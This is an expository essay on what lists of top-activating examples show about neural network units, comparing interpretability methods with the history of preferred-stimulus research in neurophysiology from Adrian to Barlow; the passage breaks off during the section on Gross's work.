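# Origins of top-activating exemplars as evidence of what a network unit means

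## What a list of top-activating examples is and what it is taken to show

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It does this through a very large number of simple arithmetic steps, using numbers set by a training process rather than by a programmer. Nobody decides in advance what a given part of the network will respond to. Interpretability researchers try to work that out after training. One of their simplest and most common methods is to pick one part of the network, run a large collection of inputs through the network, and look at the few that made that part respond most strongly. If those are nine photographs of dogs, the researcher labels the part "dog".

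The method is cheap and often informative. It is less clear how much a label that rests on nine photographs can claim.

### Units, activations and probe sets

A network calculates in stages called layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's numbers by weights, which training adjusts, then adds up the products and passes the sums on, often after setting negative ones to zero. Each of these sums is a neuron. A unit, the more general term, is an element of a network that outputs a single number, called its activation, for each input. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) counts any function of the input that outputs a single number as a unit. This includes neurons, weighted combinations of neurons, and the features of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activity using a large set of learned features, only a few of them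 active at a time.

In an image network's convolutional layers, each small filter produces many numbers per image rather than one, because it repeats the same calculation at many positions. The first layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, which the network applies at every fourth pixel, as Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. One filter's outputs at all positions form a grid of numbers called a channel. A unit in a language model also produces many numbers per input, but in a sequence, with one for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text.

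To rank whole images or passages, a researcher has to reduce these many numbers to one, usually by taking the maximum. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, did this for all 458,752 neurons of one kind in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scoring each excerpt of up to 95 tokens by its highest activation. Under that rule, an excerpt with one strongly activating word ranks above an excerpt with a moderate response throughout. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, skip the reduction and rank individual image positions, so one photograph can appear in the list several times.

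The probe set is the collection of inputs that a researcher runs through the network. For image networks it is often ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. Choi and colleagues combined a million chatbot conversations with ten billion tokens of web text. Bağcı and colleagues point out that the choice of probe set limits what anyone can find. For example, a unit that responds to sheet music will appear to respond to something else if the probe set contains none.

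### The ranking procedure

For a unit u and a probe set D, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Run every input x in D through the network and record the activation a_u(x). Where the unit produces a number at each position p, take a_u(x) = max over p of a_u(x, p).
2. Sort the inputs by a_u(x), largest first.
3. Keep the first k and discard the rest.

Ties aside, the result is the set

E_k(u) = { x in D : fewer than k inputs x′ in D have a_u(x′) > a_u(x) }.

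Each member of this set is an exemplar, an input used as evidence of what the unit means because it produces one of the unit's highest activations.

The value of k is set by convention. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes looking at the top nine images as common practice. For language models the number tends to be a little higher, and some methods sample from the high activations instead of taking the very top. *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses as a baseline a method that stores the 1,000 highest activations and draws 15 inputs from them at random. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (Hoang, Vu and Thai, 2024) instead keeps every input whose activation reaches a threshold μ. All these variants discard nearly all of the probe set. Nine images out of 1.3 million, for example, are about 0.0007% of it.

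Sorting in one direction can also hide half of a pattern when activations can be negative, so Choi and colleagues built two lists for each neuron. For one neuron, the most positive excerpts mentioned the east coast and the eastern Sierra, and the most negative ones mentioned Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest.

### Four claims behind one label

Suppose that all the exemplars share some property F. A researcher who then calls the unit an "F detector" may mean any of four things:

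- Response: the unit responds to F, in the sense that inputs with F activate it more than inputs without F generally do.
- Exclusivity: the unit responds only to F.
- Coverage: the unit responds whenever F is present.
- Use: the network uses the unit to represent F, so that its later calculations depend on it.

People who disagree about whether a unit detects something sometimes disagree about which of these is at issue. Cammarata and colleagues (2020) make a similar complaint in *Curve Detectors*, their study of units that respond to curved lines in the image network InceptionV1. They write that it is easy to show that a strong response reliably means a curve. They treat three other questions as separate and ran separate experiments on each: whether the curve itself causes the response, whether the unit responds to all sorts of curves, and whether it has some further function.

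Exclusivity fails most plainly for a polysemantic unit, one that responds to several unrelated kinds of input. The standard example, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) discuss in *Zoom In*, is a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats many of the neurons in language models as polysemantic. Sometimes the exemplars reveal the mixture. Bağcı and colleagues show a unit whose strongest images include dogs, violins and oceans, and their method for splitting units into purer parts relies on such variety appearing near the top. But if cat faces activate a unit slightly more strongly than car fronts do, its top nine exemplars may all show cats. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the top nine may reflect only one of several kinds of feature that a unit responds to.

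All four claims also depend on the reader having picked the right F. Many of the images that most strongly activate one of the curve units are photographs of clocks, so a hasty reader could label it a clock detector. If a picture shows a bird on a branch, the ranking alone does not show which of the two the unit responded to. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) recommends activation maximization, which computes an artificial input that activates the unit as strongly as possible. One reason is that this helps separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause.

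### A worked example

The following unit and all its numbers are invented. A researcher runs 10,000 text snippets through a language model and finds that the unit is active, meaning that its activation is above zero, on 200 of them. The top nine all contain a year, such as 1987 or 2014. The researcher writes down "years". A colleague then checks every snippet and counts:

| | Contains a year | No year | Total |
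|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Unit inactive | 20 | 9,780 | 9,800 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

Two standard measures of the match are precision, the share of selected inputs that have the property, and recall, the share of inputs with the property that are selected. Precision is 9/9, or 100%, among the top nine, but 60/200, or 30%, among all the active snippets. Recall for the active snippets is 60/80, or 75%.

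The data support the response claim. The unit is active on 75% of the snippets with a year and on 1.4% of those without one (140 of 9,920). The exemplars also supported the claim, since only 0.8% of the snippets contain a year and nine in a row at the top is very unlikely to be chance.

Of the 200 snippets that activate the unit, 140 (70%) contain no year, but the list misleadingly suggests that the unit responds only to years, because all nine of its snippets contain one. The 140 might be telephone numbers, football scores, or snippets with nothing in common. Ordinary sampling error does not explain the gap, since nine snippets drawn at random from the 200 would all contain a year only about once in 80,000 draws. The list is uniform because it shows only the highest activations, and in this unit those come from years.

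A reasonable defence of the label is that strong activations matter more than weak ones. Suppose that the 60 active snippets with a year have an average activation of 8 and the other 140 an average of 1. Snippets with a year then account for 77% of the total activation (480 of 620), despite being a minority of the active snippets. Cammarata and colleagues make a similar argument about a curve unit that is active in about 11% of cases and only rarely active strongly. One author sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. Weighted by activation, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the unit's output. "Curve" is therefore a fair description of most of what the unit passes on to the next layer, though the other 45% comes from labelling errors, noise or something else.

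Coverage depends on the 75%, and the exemplars contain almost no information about it. They include only nine of the 80 snippets with a year. A longer list of active inputs would still leave out the 20 that the unit misses, because their activation is zero. To find those, someone has to search for snippets that contain a year, regardless of the unit's activation. Because exemplars leave out inactive inputs, they also cannot distinguish a correct label from one that is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a unit that is active on dogs and cats but not on bears, monkeys or flamingos. Every active image shows a pet, which is also an animal, so "animal" fits the exemplars as well as "pet" does.

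None of the three percentages measures whether the network uses the unit. A unit could track years without a single error while the rest of the network ignored it. Testing for use requires changing the unit's activation and observing the output. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, describe a suitable test with the prompt "The year after Y is". The test replaces the unit's activation with the one it has for a different year and checks whether the model's answer changes to match. They applied tests of this kind to the older language model GPT-2 XL and found no evidence that individual neurons carried the concepts that machine-written descriptions had assigned to them. Researchers have since shifted much of their attention from neurons to sparse autoencoder features, which they also use to steer what a model writes.

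The literature does not agree on which ratio to call precision and which to call recall. Gale and colleagues use the terms as above. Huang and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues swap them, because they treat the label as a prediction about the unit rather than the unit as a detector of the label. For 300 neurons with highly rated descriptions, Huang and colleagues report a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, which in the terms of the example are a recall of 64% and a precision of 50%.

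### Real units with the same gap

Real cases can be, if anything, more extreme than the invented numbers. Gale and colleagues examined a unit in AlexNet for which 59 of the top 60 images show monarch butterflies, a precision of 98%. But the images they ran through the network included 1,241 monarchs, so the top 60 contain only about 5% of them, and 72 monarchs don't activate the unit at all. Counting every image with an activation above zero raises recall to 94% but lowers precision to about 1%, by their counts. A researcher could therefore truthfully report very different precision and recall for the same unit, depending on the activation threshold. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other things, which is only the response claim.

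The coverage problem in AlexNet, an old network, also affects the units now in use. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, took texts that activate a sparse autoencoder feature, had a language model write ten similar ones, and counted how many also activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth. Poor imitations do not seem to explain the failures, since human judges found 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% for genuine activating texts. Most features did well, so the finding does not discredit exemplars in general, but inspecting the activating texts alone would not have identified the 82. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) likewise describes brittle features that look coherent on their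 top examples but stop activating when someone rewords the text.

Researchers who rely on top-activating examples generally know that these show only part of a unit's behaviour. Hoang and colleagues concede that such a set may not fully characterize a neuron, but use it because earlier studies had drawn useful information from it. Choi and colleagues give the same reason, and add that the behaviour they wanted to understand sometimes depended on lower activations. Bağcı and colleagues also point to earlier successes. Those earlier studies built on a practice that goes back to neuroscience, where researchers looked for a nerve cell's preferred stimulus, the one that drives the cell most strongly among those tried.

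The method also did not require researchers to treat the top of the list as representative of the whole. Anyone who ranks a probe set has already computed an activation for every input in it, and could as easily look at the middle of the list or at a random sample of the active inputs. *Feature Visualization* says that real examples have an advantage over artificial ones because they show what activates a unit to different extents. Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for what a unit detects, and strongly activating images are part of just one.

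## Finding the stimulus that drives a cell, 1926 to 1962

To find a nerve cell's preferred stimulus, an experimenter has to record from that cell alone, which physiologists first did in the 1920s. A nerve cell sends signals along a thin fibre in brief electrical pulses called impulses, or spikes. The fibre fires if its input reaches a threshold and otherwise does not, as Pietzsch explains in *Network management* (2009). Under this all-or-none rule, a stronger stimulus cannot produce a larger spike.

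A sensory nerve fibre responds to a stronger stimulus by producing more spikes per second. Edgar Adrian and Yngve Zotterman, working in Cambridge, reported this for single fibres in 1926. Hartline (1967), in *Visual receptors and retinal interaction*, credits them with the first study of single sensory receptors. When Adrian stretched a frog's muscle further, the rate of impulses in its nerve rose from 10 to 50 a second, according to Slovaronline's *Adrian, Edgar Douglas*. The number of spikes per second, or firing rate, became the usual measure of a cell's response.

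### One fibre and a loudspeaker

To isolate single fibres, Adrian and Bronk (1928), in *The Discharge of Impulses in Motor Nerve Fibres*, took a slender branch of the nerve to a rabbit's diaphragm, which contains about 150 fibres, and cut all but a few of them with fine needles under a microscope. An amplifier and a loudspeaker turned the spikes into faint clicks, so they could follow the dissection by ear. In normal breathing a single fibre fired about 20 to 30 times a second. When they clamped the air tubes and the rabbit breathed forcibly, the rate rose to between 50 and 80, but the spikes stayed the same size.

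The loudspeaker also let experimenters discover a stimulus by accident. In 1928 Adrian had electrodes on a toad's optic nerve in a nearly dark room and could not explain the repeated noises from the loudspeaker. In an account quoted by the Royal Society of Biology, he realized that the noises matched his own movements around the room, because he was in the toad's field of view. Later experimenters deliberately changed the stimulus, listened, kept whatever made the cell fire faster, and changed it again.

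A cell's firing rate is the counterpart of a unit's activation, but it is harder to define. Under a constant stimulus to the skin, impulses are very frequent at first and then gradually become less frequent, according to the Nobel Prize's *Edgar Adrian*. An experimenter therefore has to choose between counting the opening burst and counting the steady rate. Many cells also fire without stimulation. Their response is a change from the resting rate, and a drop can be as informative as a rise.

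### Receptive fields

Haldan Keffer Hartline, an American physiologist, applied single-fibre recording to vision. In 1931 he and Clarence Graham recorded from the horseshoe crab, whose long optic nerve splits easily. Light on one facet of the crab's eye made one fibre fire, and brighter light made it fire faster. This result alone could have suggested that visual cells simply measure brightness.

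In a 1938 paper (reprinted in Ratliff's 1974 collection of his work), Hartline reported that about 20% of the fibres from the frog's eye fired for as long as the light was on. About 50% fired only when the light went on or off, and about 30% only when it went off. Each fibre responded to light on only one region of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Hartline called this region the fibre's receptive field.

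Hartline mapped receptive fields by moving a spot of light 0.05 mm wide across the retina and noting where it produced spikes. The response was strongest in the centre and faded to nothing outside an area about a millimetre across. A spot a hundredth as bright produced spikes in a much smaller region, so the measured edge of a receptive field depended partly on the brightness of the spot.

Kuffler (1953), in *Discharge Patterns and Functional Organization of Mammalian Retina*, explored the cat's retina with small spots of light, in experiments that often lasted 15 to 18 hours. He found regions with opposite effects within each receptive field. In some cells, light in the centre raises the firing rate and light in the surrounding ring lowers it, and in others the reverse is true. Light on both regions partly cancels out, so a spot that just fills the centre drives such a cell more strongly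 than a larger one. An experimenter therefore could not find the preferred stimulus simply by adding more light.

In the same year, Horace Barlow described cells in the frog's retina that were particularly sensitive to a small moving object. He noted that they could serve the frog well as "fly detectors" (Mollon, 1977, *Neural Analysis*). This is an early case of a researcher naming a cell after a stimulus that drives it well. Barlow later built a general theory of perception on findings of this kind.

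### The frog, the hemisphere and the magnets

Jerome Lettvin, Humberto Maturana, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts thought that spots of light were the wrong stimuli. They pointed out that a spot has a size, an edge, a curvature and a contrast as well as a brightness, so laws based on spots could be true but misleading. Their paper *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959) compares the eye to a man who watches the sky and reports the clouds to a weather station in code. Anyone who can see the same clouds can work out the code, but flashing lights at the man will reveal nothing about his vocabulary, even though light is all that reaches his eyes.

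They based their choice of stimuli on the frog's behaviour. A frog will starve among motionless food but leaps at any moving object about the size of an insect or worm. They decided to show frogs as wide a range of things as they could, including things a frog would eat, things it would flee from, and geometrical figures, both moving and still.

They fixed a frog to a cork platform under a moist cloth, with an electrode in its optic nerve or in the part of the brain where the nerve ends. In front of one eye they placed an aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across, with a matte grey inner surface. An experimenter moved objects attached to small magnets along the inside by sliding a large magnet over the outside. With this equipment they distinguished four operations, each belonging to its own group of fibres.

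| Operation | What drives the fibre | What makes little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained contrast detection | A sharp edge that enters the receptive field and stops there | The shape and size of the object; whether it is lighter or darker than the background |
| Net convexity detection | A small dark object, or the corner of a larger one, that moves into the field | How much darker the object is than the background |
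| Moving edge detection | Any visible edge, but only while it moves | The length of the edge; which side of it is darker |
| Net dimming detection | A fall in brightness over a wide area | The general level of light |

General lighting had almost no effect on any of the four kinds of fibre. In several tests the experimenters cut the light to about 1/300 of its original level and recorded much the same response. Anatomy also supports the grouping, because the four kinds end in four separate layers of the frog's brain, each containing a complete map of the retina. There would be no reason for the groups to match the layers if the grouping were an artefact of the chosen stimuli. The groups are less distinct than they appear in the table, though, since some convexity detectors also responded to very slightly curved edges.

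### The search and the invariance test

The summary at the head of the frog paper describes a method with two steps. The experimenter finds the kind of stimulus that causes the largest activity in a fibre, and then finds the aspect of that stimulus for which "variations in everything else cause little change in the response". In symbols, let r(s) be the firing rate for a stimulus s, and S the set of stimuli tried. The search for the largest activity picks out

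s* = the s in S with the largest r(s).

The rest of the method looks for a property F such that

r(s) ≈ r(s′) whenever F(s) = F(s′),

however much s and s′ differ in other ways. This is a test of invariance, and it can fail. A candidate F is wrong if the experimenter can keep F the same, change something else, and see the response collapse.

The work on the convexity detectors follows this pattern. If the strongest stimulus so far is a dark disc about the size of a fly, moving across the receptive field, the fibre might be responding to movement, darkness, edges, or something about small objects. Lettvin and colleagues waved a large colour photograph of grass and flowers, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye. The fibre did not respond, even though the photograph was full of moving edges. It also did not respond when they fixed a fly-sized object to the photograph and moved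 the two together, but it responded very well when they moved only the object. They also passed a dark square, slightly wider than the receptive field, across it. The fibre did not fire when a straight side was in front, but fired well when a corner was. Darkness alone is therefore not enough, and the whole object does not have to be small.

The invariance test shows that these fibres respond to, roughly, "a dark, sharply curved boundary that moves relative to its background". Lettvin and colleagues admitted that they had been tempted to call the fibres "bug perceivers", a name readers remember better than "net convexity detectors". But the fibres also respond to the corner of a large square, so "bug perceivers" adds a guess about what the response is for. That may well be a good guess, since small dark things that move by themselves in front of a frog are often food, but it does not come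 from the invariance test.

Lettvin and colleagues thought each fibre measured how much of a certain quality a stimulus contains, and they still named that quality after what excited the fibre most. They then tried to disprove their description. A ranked list of exemplars gives only the results of the search, so its reader has to do the testing.

Their test was also limited, because nobody can vary "everything else". The experimenters varied what they could move with a magnet or dim with a resistor. *Two Remarks on the Visual System of the Frog*, a later paper on the same four operations, restricts the account to silhouettes and calls it incomplete because it leaves out colour and shading. It states that, for silhouettes, each operation is invariant under changes in the average light.

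### The edge of a glass slide

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from the visual cortex of cats in 1958, at Johns Hopkins University. The cortex is the outer layer of the brain, and the part they studied, the striate cortex, is the first part of it to receive signals from the eyes. Hubel already knew that its cells were hard to activate. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *David Hubel* (2024), many cells in his earlier recordings from awake cats had responded neither to light across the whole visual field nor to his flashlight, but some of them fired when he moved his hand in front of the cat.

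For about a month the new experiments went badly. Hubel and Wiesel projected light spots, and dark spots glued to glass slides, onto the retina of an anaesthetized cat, but the cells did not respond. In *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) describes how this changed with a cell that he and Wiesel recorded from for nine hours. They got no response for the first three or four hours, and then some vague, inconsistent ones. As they were pushing a slide with a black dot into its slot, the cell suddenly fired "like a machine gun". It was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it responded only when the shadow was within a narrow range of orientations.

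Hubel and Wiesel found the real cause by varying parts of the situation separately, much as the frog experimenters did. Someone who had only logged the strongest stimulus that day would have written down "slide with black dot". Even after finding the cause, Hubel and Wiesel worried for months that the effect was an optical artefact. Hubel thought anyone should be convinced it was real by a run of neighbouring cells, recorded one after another, with different best orientations. An artefact in the cat's eye or the projector would have favoured the same orientation every time.

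### Simple and complex cells

Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, explained the preference for lines by mapping receptive fields with small spots of light. In one cell, light in a narrow vertical strip raised the firing rate and light on either side lowered it. A vertical slit of light, 1° wide and 8° long, covered the strip but not its flanks, so the cell fired strongly. A horizontal slit, which covered a little of the strip and more of the flanks, had no effect, and neither did light over the whole field.

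They later called such cells simple, because a map made with spots is enough to predict, at least roughly, how the cell will respond to other shapes. A preferred stimulus derived from such a map is better evidence than one that merely drew the strongest response of those tried. The experimenter can use the map to explain why a vertical slit should work and to predict which other stimuli should fail, and can then test them.

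The maps did not help with other cells. In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) classified 233 of 303 cells as simple and the other 70 as complex. One complex cell did not respond to round spots of any size. After trying many shapes, they found that a narrow horizontal slit drove it. The slit worked almost anywhere in the receptive field, but tilting it by even a few degrees markedly reduced the response. Widening it also weakened the response, and large rectangles that filled half the field were ineffective.

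Another complex cell responded only weakly to a dark rectangle from the projector and not at all to other projected shapes. It fired vigorously when the experimenters held a piece of black tape or a similar object against the brightly lit screen. Scattered light had kept the projector from producing a dark enough bar. With only the projector, the experimenters might have recorded the cell as sluggish, with no particular preference.

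### What a tuning curve records

In the 1959 paper, Hubel and Wiesel rotated a slit step by step and recorded the spikes at each orientation. Plotting the firing rate against the angle gives a tuning curve, which shows a cell's response over the whole range of one stimulus property. The table gives the firing rates, in spikes per second, of two invented cells for a slit tilted away from the vertical. Both cells fire 5 times a second at rest.

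| Tilt | 0° | 10° | 20° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell A | 40 | 12 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cell B | 40 | 38 | 33 | 20 | 1 |

Both cells respond most to a vertical slit, at 40 spikes a second, but A is more sharply tuned than B. By interpolation from the table, A's response above its resting rate falls by half at a tilt of about 6°, and B's at about 40°. A researcher who looked only for the preferred stimulus would miss this difference and call both cells vertical-line detectors. A resembles the sharply tuned cells of the 1962 paper, in which a tilt of more than 5° to 10° usually reduced the response greatly or abolished it. B responds to most lines that are not close to horizontal. Hubel notes that the sharpness of orientation tuning varies from cell to cell.

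The curve also includes the lowest firing rates. A horizontal slit leaves A at its resting rate but pushes B below its own, which suggests that something actively suppresses B.

A tuning curve also limits what one can infer from a response. If B fires 20 times a second, the slit may be tilted by 45° to either side, assuming the curve is symmetrical, or it may be vertical and dim. B's rate changes by about 0.5 spikes a second per degree between 20° and 45°, but by only 0.2 between 0° and 10°, so it is a better guide to small changes in tilt on the slope of the curve than near the peak, at its preferred orientation.

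Whether moderate responses matter to the animal depends on how later parts of the brain use them. Mollon describes a model in which many cells have overlapping sensitivities, and later stages identify a stimulus by where activity peaks across the group. In this model, B's 33 spikes a second for a slit tilted by 20° help determine where the peak lies, even though describing B by its preferred stimulus leaves them out.

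A single tuning curve covers one property while the experimenter holds the others fixed, so a cell sensitive to width, length and speed needs a curve for each. Even separate curves are not enough if the best width depends on orientation.

### The cost of each stimulus

The search for the best stimulus took up much of the work, even though tuning curves and invariance tests are much more informative, mainly because researchers had limited time with each cell. Hubel and Wiesel observed most of the cells in their 1962 study for one or two hours, and a few for up to nine. In 1959 they had recorded several hundred cells but studied only 45 thoroughly, for two to nine hours each.

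A rough calculation with invented round numbers shows the size of the problem. Suppose a bar of light has six adjustable properties (two coordinates of position, orientation, width, length and speed) and an experimenter wants to try ten values of each. That makes a million combinations. At 5 seconds each, including a pause, testing them all on one cell would take 58 days. A nine-hour recording allows 6,480 trials, and a one-hour recording allows 720. Showing the same cell the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet at that pace would take 75 days.

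Lettvin and colleagues gave much the same reason for not measuring how the response varies with every property of a stimulus. They wrote that studying curvature alone would require trying all arrangements of three spots, moving in many different ways. They preferred to name the quality a fibre seemed to detect.

Adjusting one property at a time is much faster. Testing ten values of each of the six properties takes 60 trials, or five minutes. But this works only if the cell gives some response to start with, because otherwise the experimenter cannot tell which changes improve the stimulus. Hubel and Wiesel found cells that responded only when the position, form, orientation and speed of the stimulus were all at their best, and a few that also required stimulation of both eyes. If a cell accepts two of the ten values of each property, 64 of the million combinations will drive it, and random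 trials at 5 seconds each would take about 22 hours on average to find one. Hubel and Wiesel occasionally took several hours to find the receptive field and work out the best stimulus, though in the end every cell responded except those that were clearly injured.

Experimenters who did not search for the stimulus that drives each cell could easily have concluded that many cells had no visual function. Richard Jung's group in Germany had stimulated the cat's visual cortex only with diffuse light, and about half of the cells did not respond. Hubel and Wiesel thought that many of the responses the group did record might have come from incoming fibres rather than cortical cells.

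Strong responses are also quicker to recognize, because a cell's response to the same stimulus varies somewhat from trial to trial. If a cell fires 5 times a second at rest and 40 times a second during a stimulus, anyone listening to the loudspeaker will notice at once. If the rate rises only from 5 to 8, and the spike counts vary as counts of random events typically do, the experimenter needs about six one-second trials of each condition before the difference is twice its standard error. Measuring a cell's weak responses therefore takes several times as many trials per stimulus as finding its strong ones.

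To save time, Hubel and Wiesel kept moving shapes in front of the cat while they advanced the electrode, which helped them notice cells that were silent at rest. They used the blurred activity of the surrounding cells as a guide to the best stimulus. They also relied on movement, since a moving slit crosses many positions in one pass and often drove cells that did not respond to stationary patterns. However, they studied 117 of the 233 simple cells mainly with moving stimuli, often without a complete map of the receptive field, and acknowledged that further study might have revealed complex properties in some of them.

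## High firing read as certainty that a feature is present, 1967 to 1972

The experimenters of the 1950s looked for strong responses mostly because recordings were short and strong responses were easy to hear. Neither reason implies that a cell's highest firing rates mean more than its moderate ones. Horace Barlow, who had described the frog's "fly detectors" in 1953, gave a reason why they might in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969). He suggested that a cell's firing rate expresses the degree of certainty that a particular pattern, which he called the cell's trigger feature, is present.

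Barlow was slow to accept that retinal cells pick out patterns. When Lettvin and colleagues reported that some of the frog's cells prefer movement in one direction, neither he nor Hartline believed much of it at first. Then Barlow remembered some "funny" results of his own. Years earlier he had tested whether each eye's cells respond only to the direction of movement that the frog's eye follows. Some cells did seem to prefer a direction, but usually not the one he had predicted, so he dropped the hypothesis and paid the preferences little attention. He wrote that he had also been preoccupied with how a cell distinguishes signal from noise.

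### A score for the evidence

Light arrives in small packets called quanta, and the number a patch of retina absorbs in a given time varies by chance even under steady light. A cell that signals increases in light will therefore sometimes receive a high count when the light has not changed. For Barlow, the central problem of pattern recognition was how to avoid such false alarms. He thought that responding to a pattern was easier than not responding to a stimulus with only some of its features.

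His proposal uses the reasoning of a statistical significance test. For a cell whose trigger feature is an increase in light, the reasoning has three steps.

1. Assume that the feature is absent, so the average count is still its old value, λ.
2. Calculate the probability p of a count at least as high as the observed count, n.
3. Take −log p as the response, so that a less probable count gives a higher response.

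If the counts vary as independent random events do (a Poisson distribution), then

response(n) = −log₁₀ P(N ≥ n), with P(N ≥ n) = Σ e^(−λ) λ^k / k!, summed over k = n, n + 1, n + 2 and so on.

Barlow plotted this for idealized cells adapted to an average of 10, 100 or 1,000 quanta. At an average of 10, a count of 15 or more has a probability of about 0.08 if the light has not changed, which gives a score of 1.1. A count of 20 or more has a probability of about 0.0035 and a score of 2.5.

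The score depends on the background as well as the change. Five extra quanta score 1.1 when the average is 10 but only 0.5 when it is 100, because counts near 100 often vary that much by chance. A 50% increase scores higher when the average is larger, with 1.1 for a rise from 10 to 15 and 5.7 for a rise from 100 to 150.

Barlow called the choice of a logarithm arbitrary but convenient for combining several probabilities. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so their logarithms add, and a later cell could combine the evidence by summing its inputs.

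Barlow and William Levick compared the calculation with two real cells from the cat's retina, changing the light on a central spot for 1.28 seconds at a time. As in the calculation, the response curves became steeper at higher light levels. But the real responses levelled off at an average of about 100 impulses a second, whereas the calculated score keeps rising. Near that ceiling, the firing rate would no longer distinguish good evidence from overwhelming evidence. Barlow concluded cautiously that graded responses "may signal" certainty.

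"Certainty" is an imprecise word for this score. The score measures how improbable the evidence would be without the feature, whereas certainty that the feature is present also depends on how common the feature is. Barlow separated the two in his example of someone walking through a dark house who has to decide whether a swing door is closed. The eyes should supply only how probable the things they register are if the door is closed, and how probable they are if it is open. Prior expectations, and how bad it would be to walk into a door, should affect the decision only after that.

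The difference can be large. As a made-up example, suppose the average count is 10 in 99% of intervals and 15 in the other 1%.

| Count | Score | Share of steady intervals that reach it | Share of brighter intervals that reach it | Share of such counts that come from brighter intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or more | 1.1 | 8.3% | 53% | 6% |
| 20 or more | 2.5 | 0.35% | 12% | 27% |
| 25 or more | 4.3 | 0.005% | 1% | 71% |

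Despite a high score of 2.5, nearly three out of four counts of 20 or more are false alarms, because increases are rare. Higher scores are still more reliable than lower ones, so the top scores are the best place to find clean instances of the feature. But only about one increase in a hundred produces a count of 25 or more, and those increases are not typical.

### The five dogmas

Three years later Barlow built a general doctrine around this idea in *Single Units and Sensation: A Neuron Doctrine for Perceptual Psychology?* (1972). Its summary, which Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reprints, lists five "speculative dogmas". In paraphrase:

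1. To understand what a nervous system does, look at how individual cells interact, not at anything larger or smaller.
2. The sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with as few active cells as possible.
3. Experience and development match the cells' trigger features to patterns that recur in the stimulation.
4. Perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level cells, each standing for a pattern of events about as complex as a word stands for.
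5. A high firing rate in such a cell "corresponds to high certainty that the trigger feature is present".

In 1969, Barlow applied the idea that high firing means certainty to retinal cells that register light going on or off. The fifth dogma applies it to cells far from the eye whose trigger features nobody had yet identified, and states it without the earlier "may". The fourth dogma makes it a theory of meaning. A stronger version in the body of the paper, quoted by Davida Teller in an essay in Noë and Thompson's *Vision and Mind* (2002), holds that active high-level cells "directly and simply cause the elements of our perception". If both dogmas are right, one word can describe a high-level cell, and its firing rate indicates only the certainty that the word applies.

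The vision scientist David Marr agreed, in a passage from his book *Vision* quoted by Information Philosopher, that nothing else in the brain is looking at what the cells are doing. But he objected to the first dogma's claim that a description of the cells is enough, because such a description leaves out the theory of what they are computing.

### From the strongest stimuli back to the feature

Barlow's argument starts from a known trigger feature and derives the response: given F, good evidence for F produces a high firing rate. An experimenter with an unfamiliar cell has only the responses, and has to argue in the other direction. The stimuli with the highest rates share some property G, so G is the trigger feature. This conclusion doesn't follow from the fifth dogma alone. It needs several further premises:

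- The response has a single peak. Parker and Newsome (1998), in *Sense and the Single Neuron*, build this into their definition of a "tuned" cell, whose response is strongest at one value of a stimulus property and declines steadily on either side. If a cell has two peaks, the strongest stimuli may all come from the higher one.
- The response orders stimuli by the evidence for the feature and by nothing else.
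- The experimenter tried good instances of the feature, including some without the things that usually accompany it.
- The experimenter can recognize what the strongest stimuli have in common.

The second premise fails in Barlow's own model when the background varies. A rise from 100 quanta to 150 scores 5.7, while a doubling from 10 to 20 scores 2.5. Someone who ranked a mixed collection of such changes would find bright scenes at the top and could reasonably label the cell "bright light", although its trigger feature is an increase. Real cells can behave similarly. Levick moved a spot of light back and forth across the receptive field of a rabbit retinal cell. The cell preferred the same direction at every background level, even when the spot was darker than the background, but it responded more vigorously when the background was brighter.

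The strongest stimuli also reveal little about what silences a cell. Barlow and Levick thought that cells in the rabbit's retina get their selectivity from veto cells, which block the response to stimuli that lack part of the trigger feature. In their scheme, a cell fires if at least one of its excitatory inputs is active and none of its veto cells are. The veto cells let through every stimulus near the top of the ranking, so an experimenter can discover what they block only by studying stimuli that failed to make the cell fire.

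### Twelve hours of paper cutouts

When Charles Gross and his colleagues studied the inferotemporal cortex, a region low on the side of a monkey's brain, nobody knew what its cells responded to. Monkeys that lose this region struggle to learn to tell things apart by sight, although their eyesight remains sharp. Gross's autobiographical essay *Charles G. Gross* describes an early attempt with diffuse light. About a quarter of the cells responded, but the responses were detectable only after the experimenters averaged 100 or more presentations. They also tried moving and stationary circles, edges and bars on about 30 cells and got no response.

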